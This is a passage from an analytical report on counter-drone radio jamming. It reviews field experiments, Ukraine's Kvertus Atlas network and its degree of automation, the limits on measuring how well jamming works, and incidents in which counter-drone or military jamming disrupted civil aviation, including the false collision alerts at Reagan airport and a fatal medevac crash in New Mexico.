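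*An Autonomous Drone System with Jamming and Relative Positioning Capabilities* describes tests that jammed the satellite navigation of a DJI Mavic at heights of 25, 30 and 50 metres and distances of 5 and 10 metres. The Mavic lost its satellite position in five of the six combinations, all except a height of 50 metres at a distance of 10 metres. The paper publishes only one result for each combination, so readers cannot tell whether height, distance or chance made the difference. The path recorded under jamming diverged widely from the true one, so the jammer clearly disrupted the Mavic's navigation, but the paper does not report that the drone landed.

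The pursuer's jamming can also disable its own satellite receiver. When that happens, the pursuer estimates its position from its motion sensors and the strength of broadcast signals such as radio and television. It listens and jams with the same radio, so it has to alternate between the two. It starts jamming when the camera puts the target within a set distance, continues until its position error passes a threshold, and then stops jamming to work out where it is.

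During a flight of about eight minutes, both phases became shorter as errors built up, so the pursuer switched between them more often. Each pause gives the target a chance to recover, although in the experiment it received signals from fewer satellites as the attacks went on. The pursuer's estimate of its own position was accurate to within 6 metres 90 per cent of the time, whereas its satellite receiver was wrong by more than that about half the time. Six metres is a large error for an aircraft flying 5 or 10 metres from another, though the camera helps by measuring the distance between them directly.

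| Study | Year | Pursuers | Prediction | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papaioannou and colleagues | 2020 | 2 to 16, simulated | 1 second | Power reaching the target |
| Papaioannou and colleagues | 2021 | 3, simulated | 1 second | Power reaching the target |
| Papaioannou and colleagues | 2022 | 3 to 9, simulated | 3 to 5 seconds | Target within 20 metres |
| Souli and colleagues | 2020 | 1, real | None | No success rate |
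| *An Autonomous Drone System with Jamming and Relative Positioning Capabilities* | 2022 | 1, real | None | Loss of satellite position |

None of these studies combines the prediction used in the simulations with the real jammers used in the flights. The group later built a system with several drones, which Souli, Kolios and Ellinas published in 2023 as *Multi-Agent System for Rogue Drone Interception*. *GPS-Triggered Adaptive Trajectory Control and SDR-Based RF Jamming for UAV Geofencing* compares earlier systems and lists this one as validated on hardware but without a trigger based on the drone's position.

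### A rule that jams at the boundary

The same paper on geofencing (enforcing a virtual boundary around an area) gives a useful account of delay. In its experiment, a base station repeatedly calculates the drone's distance from the boundary. Within the last kilometre, it orders the drone to slow down and descend. If the drone still reaches the boundary, and the base station confirms that the flight is unauthorised or not complying, the system starts jamming.

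Reaching a decision takes 1,033 milliseconds, of which 1,000 are spent waiting for the next position update and 33 passing the position to the onboard processor, sending it over Wi-Fi and comparing it with the boundary. In that time a drone covers 15.5 metres at 15 metres per second and 52 metres at 50 metres per second. The total excludes the time the jammer needs to take effect and any lost-link timer on the drone.

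The rule triggers jamming only when the drone reaches the boundary, so every delay lets the drone get further inside. A rule based on prediction could start jamming a second or two earlier, but it would also jam some drones whose pilots were about to turn back.

The bigger difficulty is that the drone reports its own position through a module the researchers attached, which a hostile pilot would not fit. A defender could instead use a radar that measures ten times a second, which would cut the longest wait to a tenth of a second. But the radar would first have to find the drone, build a track and distinguish it from birds and authorised flights, and the 1,033 milliseconds do not include the time this takes.

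### Official trials

Official trials test equipment that a government or an airport might buy. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has run a programme to test counter-drone systems at airports, where a mistake could affect airliners. In that programme, 62 per cent of the detection systems and 33 per cent of the mitigation systems completed testing. The gap is not surprising, since most detection equipment only monitors drones, whereas mitigation equipment has to interfere with them.

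These are the percentages of products that completed the tests. A product may have finished despite performing badly, or dropped out for reasons unrelated to its performance. Mitigation also includes methods other than jamming. The 33 per cent figure therefore does not estimate q, the chance that jamming would stop a hostile drone, and multiplying it by 62 per cent would not give the success rate of a complete system.

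In 2026 the FAA has also been working towards a limit on the radio emissions that counter-drone equipment may produce near airports. The problem drew public attention after airliners approaching Washington received false collision warnings in 2025. Regulators could set the limit at the transmitter or at the aircraft. A limit at the transmitter is easy to check, but it applies equally to a jammer beside the runway and one 5 kilometres away. A limit at the aircraft follows the risk more closely because the permitted power rises with the square of the distance, so a jammer one kilometre from an aircraft could radiate only a hundredth as much power as one 10 kilometres away.

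A limit below the power a jammer would otherwise use will shorten its reach. If a limit cut the concert team's power to a quarter, its jammer would reach 150 metres instead of 300, and jamming would begin when the drone was 10 seconds from the crowd instead of 20. An airport under such a limit might need several weaker jammers closer to the likely flight paths, or a countermeasure that does not transmit.

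*PROTECDOME* (Souli, Pettemeridis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for protecting public spaces, partly funded by the European Union's Internal Security Fund. It merges data from cameras, microphones and radio sensors, shows the result on a web page and alerts the police. In an outdoor demonstration, the system detected, tracked and located a drone inside a designated area, while the researchers were still adding the active radar. They published no figures for accuracy or false alarms, so the demonstration may reveal little about how well the system works. The system as they describe it has no jammer.

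Simulations are much easier to learn from than field trials because researchers know the target's true position and can measure every error, repeat a scenario 50 times and switch off one part of the system to see what it contributed. The weakness is that researchers also choose how the radio waves, sensors and target behave. A field trial avoids this, but readers can use it to correct a simulation only if the testers publish their measurements.

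### How many flights a fair test needs

Common measures would make trials easier to compare. The geofencing researchers match their two measures, how often jamming succeeds and how often it starts wrongly, to those in *Standardized evaluation of counter-drone systems*, which De Cubber, Doroftei and colleagues published in 2025. Testers would also have to agree on what success means. In the geofencing experiment it meant a broken control link, and in the Cyprus flights it meant a lost satellite position. An airport manager wants the drone to leave the approach path or come down somewhere safe, and it may do neither even if it loses one of these signals.

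A convincing test also needs many flights. To be 95 per cent confident that a jammer works at least 95 per cent of the time, testers would need 59 successes in a row. Showing the same for each of five types of drone at each of three distances would take 885 flights, and a single failure in any group would mean flying more. The six combinations in the Cyprus table fall far short of this.

Testing the false-alarm rate takes even more evidence. In the earlier example, jamming on an alarm was worthwhile only if the rate fell to about 0.2 per cent. To show with the same confidence that a system achieves this, testers would have to record about 1,500 harmless tracks without one false alarm. They could collect these tracks at little expense by leaving the system running at the site for some weeks with the transmitter disconnected, logging each time it would have jammed. They could also use the log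 to measure how far each predicted path was from the real one at the full 20 or 30 seconds that the decision needs.

Tests with the transmitter disconnected would not show how drones behave once they lose their signals. That requires live jamming on a remote range, using drones with lost-link settings as varied as those their owners choose. If testers also published the flight paths, engineers would have the recordings of jammed drones that today's prediction software lacks.

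## Jamming networks in use in Ukraine and elsewhere

Ukrainian units jam far more drones in a week than the Cyprus and geofencing experiments did in total, but they rarely publish what happened to each one. Many of their targets are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by live video, usually into a target. Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones* (2025) says a typical front-line jammer with an all-round antenna has a range of 200 to 300 metres. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s secret weapon against Russia’s drone swarms* (2025), Serhii Skoryk of the Ukrainian jammer maker Kvertus says that even the smallest drones can fly at 80 miles per hour (about 36 metres per second). At that speed a drone crosses 300 metres in about eight seconds. Kvertus wants to stop drones much further away by linking its detectors and jammers in a network called Atlas.

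### How Atlas works

Atlas combines two of the company's products, a passive receiver called Azimuth and a jammer called Mirage. Azimuth listens for drones' control and video links without transmitting. According to Mezha's *Kvertus has introduced an electronic warfare system that can block signals*, it measures how much of the spectrum a drone's signal occupies and sends targeting data to the Mirage, which a person can control from anywhere in Ukraine. Armada International's *No Pasarán*, from early 2025, describes a usual set of one control station, one Azimuth and four Mirages.

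Kvertus presented the Atlas project in Kyiv in January 2025. dev.ua's *No other global manufacturer has anything like it* reports that the company's chief executive, Yaroslav Filimonov, said there that Atlas would protect the area 2 to 3 kilometres from the front line, while soldiers' own jammers on vehicles and in trenches would keep working as before. The operator can set frequencies centrally so that the network does not jam those used by Ukrainian drones.

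Kvertus says that Azimuth can detect drones 30 kilometres away. A drone flying at 36 metres per second would then take 13 minutes to come within 1.8 kilometres, the shortest range the company has given for the Mirage. If the pilot launched it only 10 kilometres away, the operator would still have almost four minutes, compared with the concert team's 30 seconds. Predicting a drone's path is therefore less important for Atlas, and a person has time to consider each drone, provided that few arrive at once.

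The ranges are uncertain. Rozouvan reports in *Ukraine's Kvertus develops defence system for ‘neutralising' UAVs at 1,800 m* that in February 2025 the company's marketing chief gave a jamming range of 1,800 metres. Skoryk had said 5 kilometres a month earlier, and by August Kvertus was claiming 8 kilometres with an all-round antenna and 20 with a directional one. The figures may describe different versions, but the gap is large, since a jammer that reaches 8 kilometres covers about 20 times the area of one that reaches 1.8. A single range also means little without the pilot's distance from the drone and transmitter power. Soldiers may also get less than the stated range. Anatolii Khrapchynskyi of Piranha Tech, another Ukrainian manufacturer, told Ukrainska Pravda that some soldiers had hidden antennas in metal boxes or under nets that blocked the signal.

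All these ranges come from Kvertus. The dev.ua reporter at the launch saw a presentation and could not tell which of the promises were marketing. Euromaidan Press reporter David Kirichenko visited a jamming post at the front and was there when its jammer started up, but that post used a different system, Damba.

The claim that soldiers use Atlas has better support. Rozouvan reports that Kvertus confirmed its use by several brigades in the combat zone, and NextGen Defense reports that the first systems were going to an artillery brigade. At the launch, an artillery reconnaissance commander from the National Guard praised Atlas for letting his unit's drones fly unhindered, but he was a guest at the maker's event and gave no measurements.

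### What the operator's button does

Padgett, in *Ukrainian firm vows to build 'wall of jammers’ to blind Russian drones*, quotes Filimonov as saying that soldiers can suppress drones "just by pushing the one button". Before anyone presses it, the software has detected the signal, measured it and located its source. The operator then decides whether to jam and which Mirages to use. At the launch, Skoryk gave the example of an operator starting the 1st, 15th and 43rd Mirage together.

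Kvertus's descriptions differ on whether a person has to activate the jamming. Rozouvan wrote in February 2025 that the operator makes the decision and that the company planned to automate some of this. At about the same time, Kvertus told Armada International that detection and jamming could run without human intervention. NextGen Defense says only that the software makes "some decisions on its own". Perhaps the function existed but units were not yet using it.

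Kirichenko also writes that the Mirages "operate autonomously", so soldiers do not have to switch them on by hand. Skoryk explains that too many people have died doing that, and Filimonov likewise says that the button saves soldiers from going under fire. Both reasons would apply equally to a remote control, so a jammer with no soldier beside it may still need approval from a person in a bunker many kilometres away.

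It is also unclear how much jamming an operator approves with one press. If the press starts a Mirage that runs until somebody stops it, the operator has approved jamming in an area for a period, and they make no separate decision about drones that arrive later.

Kvertus wants one operator to control thousands of devices, but the post that Kirichenko visited needed at least two people to look after the jammer. In nearby bunkers, one person handled the intercepted video, another tracked the drone's location and a third did the jamming. One Ukrainian corps recorded up to 400 FPV attacks a day in its area in September 2025, according to the 7th Rapid Response Corps' *Vadym Pliasov on Digitalization and Technology at Radio NV* (2025). At 400 a day, attacks come every 3.6 minutes on average, which one person might manage. An operator responsible for ten such areas would face a new attack about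 every 22 seconds, and more often when attacks came in waves, so would find it hard to avoid using the automatic mode.

### How much of the front Atlas covers

The plan is to cover the whole front, which Kvertus puts at about 1,300 kilometres. According to Ukrainska Pravda, the company estimates that this would take 6,000 Mirages and 300 Azimuths and cost more than 5 billion hryvnias (about 120 million US dollars). Spread evenly, that would be a jammer every 217 metres and a detector every 4.3 kilometres. By August 2025 Kvertus had raised 10 per cent of the money.

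According to Padgett's article, which seems to date from late October 2025, the technology protected around 300 kilometres of the front, or 23 per cent. Kvertus does not appear to have published a newer figure. Evertiq's *UAV defence moves beyond standalone systems* (2026), which previewed a talk by Filimonov, does not state the length protected.

A tenth of the budget would pay for about 130 kilometres at the planned density, less than half of the 300 kilometres. Kvertus may have raised more between August and October, and Filimonov told Padgett that the state, individual brigades, charities and businesses were all buying equipment, perhaps partly outside the appeal. Alternatively, the devices may stand further apart than planned. Production is unlikely to have been the limit, because 300 kilometres would need about 1,400 Mirages and Kvertus said in January 2025 that it was making more than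 200 a month.

Yaroslav Kalinin, director of Infozakhyst, another Ukrainian manufacturer, told Ukrainska Pravda that building such a network is beyond a single firm and that the army should connect the equipment it already has. His firm makes some of that equipment, so he too has an interest in which approach is chosen. A military centre now sets a common protocol for collecting data from jammers and sending them commands, which should make his approach easier. Filimonov says that Atlas is open to other makers' devices. He also told Evertiq that systems without shared control may interfere with one another, which is an argument for either approach.

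### Other ways of dividing the work

BAE Systems, a British arms company, is developing the BAE Systems Anti Threat System (BATS). According to BAE Systems' *AI-enabled Electromagnetic Warfare* (2026), the software detects and identifies a drone and shows the user options for stopping it. The user chooses, so there is a human in the loop, but the software influences the choice because it determines which options are listed.

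Regulus, which sells jamming and spoofing equipment, writes in *The Science of Airspace Defense* that a jammer connected to its radio detector starts automatically, in less than a second, on the right bands for each drone that the software has classified. The company does not mention anyone approving the jamming. Type recognition therefore triggers the jammer, and an error can disrupt a harmless drone before anybody has looked at it. Regulus claims 99.99 per cent detection "with minimal false alarms" but describes no test.

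The Indian company Indrajaal argues for taking people out of individual decisions. Its *Autonomous Counter-Drone Systems Explained* describes software that chooses and carries out the countermeasure, while people oversee it and step in for "escalation decisions". The company calls this keeping humans in the loop, but the usual term is humans on the loop. Its main argument is that dozens of drones may arrive within seconds in a swarm, too many for an operator to handle one by one. This is a good argument for automation during a swarm, but a weak one for automation over a city on an ordinary day, when most unknown drones are likely to be harmless.

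Indrajaal is also the only one of the jamming companies to mention a predicted path. In a general account of how counter-drone systems work, it says that they predict a drone's trajectory while tracking it, but it does not mention prediction when describing its own software. It lists the threat's classification, its proximity and the "operational context" as the things that determine the countermeasure, and does not include the predicted path.

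The clearest claim about prediction concerns a warning system that does not jam drones, made by the American arms company Lockheed Martin. *NetSense™ system combines 5G, commercial technology and AI* (2026) describes a service that uses radio measurements from an existing mobile network. Its software interprets changes in a drone's flight path, predicts its next moves and alerts the customer. The company says that a July 2026 demonstration in the Miami area validated the technology, but it does not say how far ahead the software predicts or how large its errors are. Mistakes do less harm here than in a jamming system, because a false warning only wastes a guard's time.

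| System | What the software does | What a person does | Is a predicted path claimed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | Finds the drone's radio links and passes data to the jammers | Chooses and starts jammers, though Kvertus says this can be automatic | No |
| BATS | Identifies the drone and lists options | Chooses an option | No |
| Regulus | Classifies the drone and starts the jammer | Not stated | No |
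| Indrajaal | Chooses and carries out the countermeasure | Oversees and handles escalation | Only in a general account of tracking |
| NetSense | Predicts the drone's next moves and sends an alert | Decides how to respond to the alert | Yes, for warning only |

None of these companies publicly claims that its system uses predictions 20 or 30 seconds ahead to decide when to start jamming. Software marked "no" in the table may still make predictions, since any system that keeps a radar track probably predicts a fraction of a second ahead.

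### How many drones jamming stops

The broadest figure comes from Maksym Skoretskyi, who heads electronic warfare for the Ukrainian Ground Forces. He said that jamming neutralises more than half of Russian aerial targets, according to Odessa Journal's undated article *Defence Forces*. He seems to count both drones that lose control before reaching their target and those that miss it by a wide margin. The article does not explain who counts them or which types of drone are included.

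The Air Force instead counts the aerial targets that Ukraine destroys. Romanenko (2026), in *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones*, quotes a Ukrainian colonel who said in February 2026 that interceptor drones accounted for 30 per cent of them. If Russia sent 100 drones, jamming diverted 50 and defenders destroyed another 40, interceptors would account for 12 of the 100. Both officers could be right, and subtracting the interceptors' share from 100 does not give the share for jamming.

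The 413th "Raid" Regiment reported suppressing 696 drones in 19 days, about 37 a day, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian unit downs 696 Russian drones in 19 days without firing shot*, which seems to date from summer 2026. Of these, 646 were FPV drones and 50 were Molniyas, a cheap model that is hard to see on radar. The regiment did not say how many drones got through, so its success rate cannot be calculated from these figures.

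The 7th Corps says that 90 to 95 per cent of the FPV attacks in its area do not reach their targets, which would still leave 20 to 40 successful attacks on a day with 400. That rate reflects more than jamming, because the centre responsible for it also uses air defence, drones and intelligence. In dev.ua's *We know that the threat is diverse*, Filimonov, who sells jammers, puts the figure for Ukraine's defences at about 80 per cent, which he says they achieve only when jamming, mobile gun crews, physical barriers and interceptors work together.

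A rate of failed attacks also includes drones that would have failed anyway, because of a flat battery, a hill that blocked the signal or a pilot's mistake. If 60 of every 100 drones would have missed without any defence, a failure rate of 90 to 95 per cent means the defenders stopped between 75 and 88 per cent of the other 40. While the defences are running, nobody can measure how many drones would have missed without them.

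More than one crew may also claim the same drone. In dev.ua's *Electronic warfare doesn't work*, from June 2026, Filimonov explains that some long-range drones start circling or flying figures of eight when jammed, which gives an interceptor more time to reach them. If an interceptor then destroys the drone, the jamming crew could honestly report it as suppressed and the interceptor crew could honestly report it as destroyed.

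Defenders can sometimes check whether jamming stopped a drone. Ukrainska Pravda notes that some detection systems intercept a drone's video, so a crew may see the picture break up when the jammer starts. But the picture also disappears when the drone hits something. Soldiers could settle more cases by examining the wreckage if it fell where they could safely collect it.

An officer who leads electronic warfare in the Khartiia Brigade told Ukrainska Pravda that few units keep detailed records of their jamming equipment and that command gives no clear guidance on reporting. Those who publish results often stand to gain from them, since a unit may want more equipment and a manufacturer wants customers. When journalists asked Filimonov about claims that jamming no longer works, he blamed a Russian disinformation campaign and said the critics should provide evidence. Such a campaign may well exist,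 but buyers can reasonably expect the seller to provide evidence that the equipment works.

### Drones without a radio link

Some drones trail an optical fibre that carries the pilot's commands and the video, so they have no radio link for a jammer to break or Azimuth to detect. In Euromaidan Press' *Jamming no longer works*, a Ukrainian commander says of these drones, "Jamming no longer works". Other drones use radio for most of the flight but can follow a target by themselves after losing the link. Jamming helps against these only if it breaks the link early enough. A crew that sees the link fail may record a success even though the drone goes on to hit its target.

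StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) says that 24 per cent of Russian drones and 32 per cent of Ukrainian drones fly on fibre, but it doesn't explain the figures, so they are rough at best. If the Russian figure is right and jamming stops 60 per cent of the drones that use radio, then of every 100 drones, Atlas would not detect the 24 on fibre and would stop about 46 of the other 76. About 54 would get through, compared with 40 if they all used radio.

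A system that also has radar would detect the fibre-optic drones, but its operators might waste jamming on them. If they could not tell these drones from ones that can be jammed, the chance that jamming succeeds, q, would fall from 0.6 to about 0.46, and the threshold for jamming in the earlier example would rise from 0.31 to 0.38. It is better to separate the two kinds before jamming. BAE Systems says that BATS can combine radio receivers with radar and other sensors to flag fibre-optic and autonomous drones and alert operators that these need a physical response.

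Filimonov replies in Novyny.LIVE's *Why electronic warfare support systems take off in 2026* that fibre has not replaced radio, arguing that the cable adds cost and weight, can snag and makes drones harder to manoeuvre among buildings. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but other evidence supports him. Ukrainska Pravda reported in August 2025 that Russia would continue to have plenty of radio-controlled drones, and the Raid Regiment could hardly have jammed 646 FPV drones if most had flown on fibre. The Kyiv Independent reports that fibre-optic drones cost significantly more than radio-controlled ones and that the price of cable has soared. If the price fell again, a larger share of drones could fly on fibre.

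Drones that find and attack targets on their own would be a bigger problem for jammers, because they would need neither a radio link nor a cable. Filimonov wrote in January 2026 that nobody had mass-produced them in 2025, though tests were under way, and he accepted that defenders would need a different kind of long-range sensor to find them. Regulus concedes that jamming and spoofing do not work on autonomous drones that navigate by their own motion sensors, and it plans to sell an interceptor for them. Path prediction would matter more for an interceptor than for a jammer, because an interceptor has to meet the drone in the air.

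## Incidents in which jamming and counter-drone equipment disturbed other aircraft

In the decision rule, K is the harm a jammer does to other users of the spectrum. Planners can calculate how far the interference reaches, but incident reports are the best evidence of what happens to a crew that flies into it. But in several of the best-known cases, the equipment was not a jammer, or the people running it were not trying to stop a drone.

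### False collision warnings at Reagan airport

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, TCAS, that works independently of air traffic control. It queries nearby aircraft by radio and uses their automatic replies to work out their distance and whether they are getting closer. A traffic advisory alerts the crew to another aircraft, while a more urgent resolution advisory tells them how to avoid an imminent collision, for example by descending.

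On 1 March 2025, several crews approaching Washington's Reagan National Airport received warnings about aircraft that did not exist. One crew, at about 1,200 feet (370 metres), told controllers that "there was something diving straight onto us", according to FLYING's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* (2025). Some of the warnings were instructions to descend, which is risky so close to the ground. The crews had good reason to believe the warnings, since a mid-air collision near the same airport had killed 67 people a month earlier.

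At a hearing on 27 March, Senator Ted Cruz, chair of the Senate commerce committee, accused the Secret Service and the Navy of testing counter-drone equipment in the band that TCAS uses. He said the FAA had warned both against it, according to FlightGlobal. Chris Rocheleau, then acting head of the FAA, confirmed his account. Cruz called the effect on the flights inadvertent (Funk, 2025, *Secret Service anti-drone test accidentally sent D.C. flights urgent cockpit alerts*).

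Sources differ slightly on the number of affected flights. Shepardson (2025), in the Reuters story *Secret Service, Navy Counter-Drone Technology Testing Led to Faulty Cockpit Alerts*, put it at a dozen or more. House Transportation Committee Democrats (2025) published a letter of 14 April that listed ten resolution advisories and three abandoned landings in the first week of March. Shepardson's figure may include flights whose crews received only the milder traffic advisory.

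The letter, which two senior Democrats sent to the transport and homeland security secretaries, also contains the most detailed account of the cause. The FAA had analysed the spectrum and traced the alerts to Secret Service counter-drone equipment at a nearby military site. The FAA had approved the equipment for a particular frequency range, with filters to keep its transmissions out of neighbouring bands. It found that the Secret Service had run the equipment outside those settings and had not notified the FAA that it was switching it on.

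The Secret Service told FLYING that it "did not conduct any drone system testing" in the Washington area on 1 March. This does not deny all involvement, and could be true if the Navy ran the test or if the Secret Service was using the equipment operationally. About two weeks after FLYING published the denial, the two Democrats were still asking whether the equipment had been on test or responding to a possible drone, and whether it was for detection or mitigation. Detection radar also transmits, so the source may have been a sensor and not a jammer.

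If the FAA's account is right, the fault lay in a human decision to use the wrong settings and in poor coordination. A notification would at least have given controllers a likely explanation for the first false warning. No published account attributes the incident to automation, and software that refused to transmit outside the approved settings might have prevented it. Testing can also catch such problems beforehand. FAA's *TSA cUAS Testing Support* (2026) reports that FAA staff recorded the emissions of each mitigation system in a government trial in Florida in July 2026.

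The incident also shows that K includes more than lost signals. A map of where a jammer blocks reception would not have shown that crews would manoeuvre to avoid aircraft that were not there.

### The airspace closures at El Paso

Counter-drone equipment can disrupt flights without interfering with any signal. In February 2026 the FAA abruptly closed the airspace around El Paso, Texas, after the use of an anti-drone laser. According to Fortune (2026), the military's lasers led the FAA to close Texas airspace twice within about a month. The Pentagon and the FAA then agreed to test the lasers at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico on 7 and 8 March to address the FAA's safety concerns.

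Vasquez (2026), a congressman from New Mexico, blamed the February closure on inadequate coordination between the FAA, the border agency and the Pentagon. His letter does not mention the laser's target. IBTimes UK's *Experimental US Military GPS Jamming Allegedly Contributed to Fatal Medevac Crash* hints that officials at first misidentified the target, but this is not enough to establish that they did. A clearer example of misidentification occurred at the 2019 Super Bowl, where an FBI team nearly stopped an authorised film crew's drone.

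Misidentifying a target and failing to notify the FAA need different remedies. Better recognition software might stop a team from firing at a harmless object, but it would not ensure that the FAA knew a laser was about to fire across an airport's approach. A laser beam continues past a target it misses, so firing at even a correctly identified drone can justify closing the airspace.

### The medical flight in New Mexico

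Shortly after midnight on 14 May 2026, an air ambulance, a twin-engined Beech C90, hit a mountain in New Mexico while flying from Roswell to collect a patient in Ruidoso. The two pilots and two nurses on board died. The US military was jamming GPS in the area at the time. The times below come from the *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents.

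| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 23:52 | The aircraft takes off |
| 23:58 | Its broadcast positions start to arrive about once a minute instead of every 2 to 3 seconds |
| 00:00 | The crew reports losing GPS and asks for a heading |
| 00:01 | The controller asks a supervisor to have the jamming stopped |
| About 00:05 | The supervisor contacts the military |
| 00:07 | The position data return to normal |
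| 00:08 | The crew reports seeing Ruidoso, and the controller clears it to approach by sight |
| About 00:10 | The supervisor tells the military it can resume, and the gaps in the data return |
| 00:15 | The aircraft hits the mountain |

Aircraft normally get the positions they broadcast from GPS, so the gaps in this aircraft's data are a fairly reliable sign of when jamming affected it. They suggest that the military paused the jamming for only about three minutes.

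In a statement on 5 August, the investigators wrote that they had "not yet determined the probable cause or any contributing factors", according to Stars and Stripes (2026). Their final report is due in 2027. Some accounts make much stronger claims. King (2026) is headlined *Civilian Medevac Crash Likely Caused By Military GPS Jamming Exercise*, and UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026) describes the preliminary report as the first in which the board has held jamming to be a factor. The Department of the Interior's safety bulletin, *GPS Interference Testing* (2026), is closer to the evidence. According to the bulletin, jamming may have contributed to the crew's loss of navigation. Whether it did is a separate question from why the aircraft hit the mountain.

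The jamming changed the flight. The crew reported losing GPS but at first still asked for a GPS approach, a fixed route with minimum heights that keep an aircraft clear of the ground. The controller directed the aircraft north, and during that turn the crew asked instead for the airport's other instrument approach, which uses radio beams from the ground. Before the aircraft could line up for that approach, the crew reported seeing Ruidoso from about 31 miles away, accepted clearance to approach by sight and turned towards the airport. The Capitan Mountains, which rise to 10,201 feet, lay between the aircraft and the airport.

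In WTOP News' *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane’s GPS system before it crashed* (2026), retired airline pilot John Cox argues that losing GPS should not lead to losing an aircraft, and asks why a crew that could see the runway would fly into a mountain. But the crew reported seeing Ruidoso, not the runway. On a clear, moonless night like that one, a town's lights are visible from far away, but an unlit ridge in front of the town may not be.

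Other experts told WTOP News that the crew could have relied on ground-based navigation, but that may not have been possible for the landing. The airport's automatic weather station was out of service, and according to the airport's charts, crews may not fly either of its two instrument approaches without the local air-pressure setting, which altimeters need to show the correct height. The broken weather station may therefore have mattered as much as the jamming.

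The jamming resumed about five minutes before the crash, while the aircraft was descending towards the mountains. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Safety Notice SN–2025/006* (2025) lists the loss of terrain functions among the effects of interference with satellite navigation. A terrain-warning system that depended on GPS might therefore have failed in those minutes, but the preliminary report does not mention whether the aircraft had one. A separate tracking device on board recorded GPS positions throughout the flight, so the jamming did not disable every receiver. Todd Humphreys, a GPS researcher at the Texas laboratory, points out that certified aviation receivers can use technology more than a decade old and rely heavily on a single GPS frequency.

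The crew had received an official notice that GPS might fail within a radius of 240 nautical miles (444 kilometres) at 10,000 feet, an area about twice the size of New Mexico. The crash happened about 111 kilometres from the centre of that circle, 14 minutes before that night's warning period ended. Such a broad warning is cautious, but pilots can learn very little from it about where GPS will fail.

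The exercise does not seem to have been about stopping drones, which the preliminary report never mentions. Truthout's *Pentagon Seemingly Caused a Medevac Plane to Crash, Killing Everyone Onboard* identifies the event as NAVFEST, an annual gathering at which electronic-warfare units test things such as GPS jamming, and mentions drones only as a common target of jamming in modern war. King describes it as a test of navigation systems and of working without GPS. Humphreys thinks the aircraft probably lost GPS because of "cover jamming", which the Army uses around the range to drown out the false GPS signals from its own tests so that they do not mislead civilian aircraft.

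The case is still relevant to counter-drone jamming because the interference took so long to stop. Normal data returned 6 minutes and 17 seconds after the controller's request, and nearly four of those minutes passed before the supervisor reached the military. At 150 knots, its speed near the end, the aircraft would have covered 29 kilometres over the whole period. A team defending a concert might start and finish jamming in less time than that, so a phone call cannot be the team's main safeguard.

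It is too early to assign fault. People made the important decisions, including the crew's choice to approach by sight and the supervisor's choice to let the jamming resume, and nothing in the preliminary report suggests that an automatic system made any of them. Coordination worked, but it was slow.

### Britain's warnings about jamming

In Britain, the concern is planned, or at least authorised, jamming. In *Upcoming Jamming Activity Jul/Aug 2026* (2026), the CAA told pilots to expect "a significant number" of jamming activities in those two months, most of them affecting satellite navigation and the licence-exempt frequencies that drones and some cockpit devices use. It gave no figure or comparison with earlier years.

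*Civil Aviation Authority issues guidance as counter-drone technology disrupts UK airspace* (sUAS News, 2026) quotes the authority on a "dramatic increase" in jamming by the military and law enforcement, mainly to counter drones. But the attached document is a 2023 circular, and the authority's own alert refers pilots to the same circular, so the guidance is probably not new and the increase may have happened by 2023. Buono, a director at the authority, has also written of a dramatic increase, but in satellite interference associated with conflict zones.

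sUAS News reports that large military trials have affected GPS receivers up to 100 nautical miles (185 kilometres) away and at heights of up to 40,000 feet. Organisers must coordinate with affected airspace users, and published maps mark where interference is unlikely, possible or probable. According to Ofcom's *GPS jamming exercises* (2023), a military authority approves such tests after consulting air traffic and maritime bodies. After a report about the Sennybridge range in Wales, CHIRP, a British scheme through which pilots report safety concerns, reminded private pilots to stay proficient with charts and other navigation aids.

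Advance notice works best for exercises. The authority usually publishes a notice a few days ahead, whereas a team that meets an unexpected drone has seconds to act. According to sUAS News, the police now also use lower-power jammers at major events and in unplanned emergencies. Planners could warn of possible jamming before an event, but in an emergency elsewhere, a pilot's first warning may be losing the signal. Pilots are asked to report jamming they had no notice of, which can help the authority find illegal jammers and improve its predictions. These warnings are not linked to any accident, so there is no fault to assign.

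### Jamming one's own drones

Jamming on the licence-exempt frequencies also affects the defenders' own drones. According to sUAS News, a jammed drone may miss commands or receive corrupted ones, and its return-home and geofencing functions may fail. A police force that jams at a public event could therefore lose the camera drone it is using to look for the intruding drone's pilot.

Ukrainian accounts suggest that jammers at the front also disturb friendly drones. A commander who praised Kvertus's Atlas network for letting his unit's drones fly unhindered implied that other jammers had hindered them, and the network's central frequency settings are meant to prevent this. These accounts come from Kvertus and the commander, who was its guest. Nobody appears to have published a count of friendly drones lost this way, and units have little incentive to do so.

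The formula for the jamming-to-signal ratio shows why it is hard to avoid jamming friendly drones. If a Ukrainian pilot sits next to a jammer ten times as powerful as the pilot's controller, the drone is always equally far from both, so the ratio at the drone is 10 however far it flies. If an enemy drone is 3 kilometres from the jammer and 1 kilometre from its own pilot, whose controller is as powerful as the Ukrainian one, the ratio is 10 × 1²/3², or about 1.1. The ratio for the Ukrainian drone at the same spot is nine times as high.

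Defenders can avoid jamming friendly drones by leaving those drones' frequencies clear, but the enemy can then use the same frequencies. Defenders can also pause the jammers. If they do so for ten minutes in every hour, an attack at a random moment has a one-in-six chance of meeting no jamming, and an enemy who notices the pauses can improve those odds by timing attacks to match them.

These incidents usually result from poor coordination. The jammer works as intended, but its operator doesn't know who else is flying. Automated software with an up-to-date list of friendly flights could hold back the jammer, but software that jams every drone signal it recognises would also jam friendly drones of the same model as the hostile ones.

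### How much aviation interference there is

About 900 flights a day encounter GPS interference, according to Benoit Figuet, whose company tracks it from flight data. Hunt's *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* quotes this figure from spring 2026 and reports that most of the disruption is around the Middle East, the Black Sea and the Baltic. Finland's transport agency received 1,704 reports of interference in 2025 and 421 in January and February 2026. The daily average rose from 4.7 to 7.1, although two winter months are a short period to compare with a full year.

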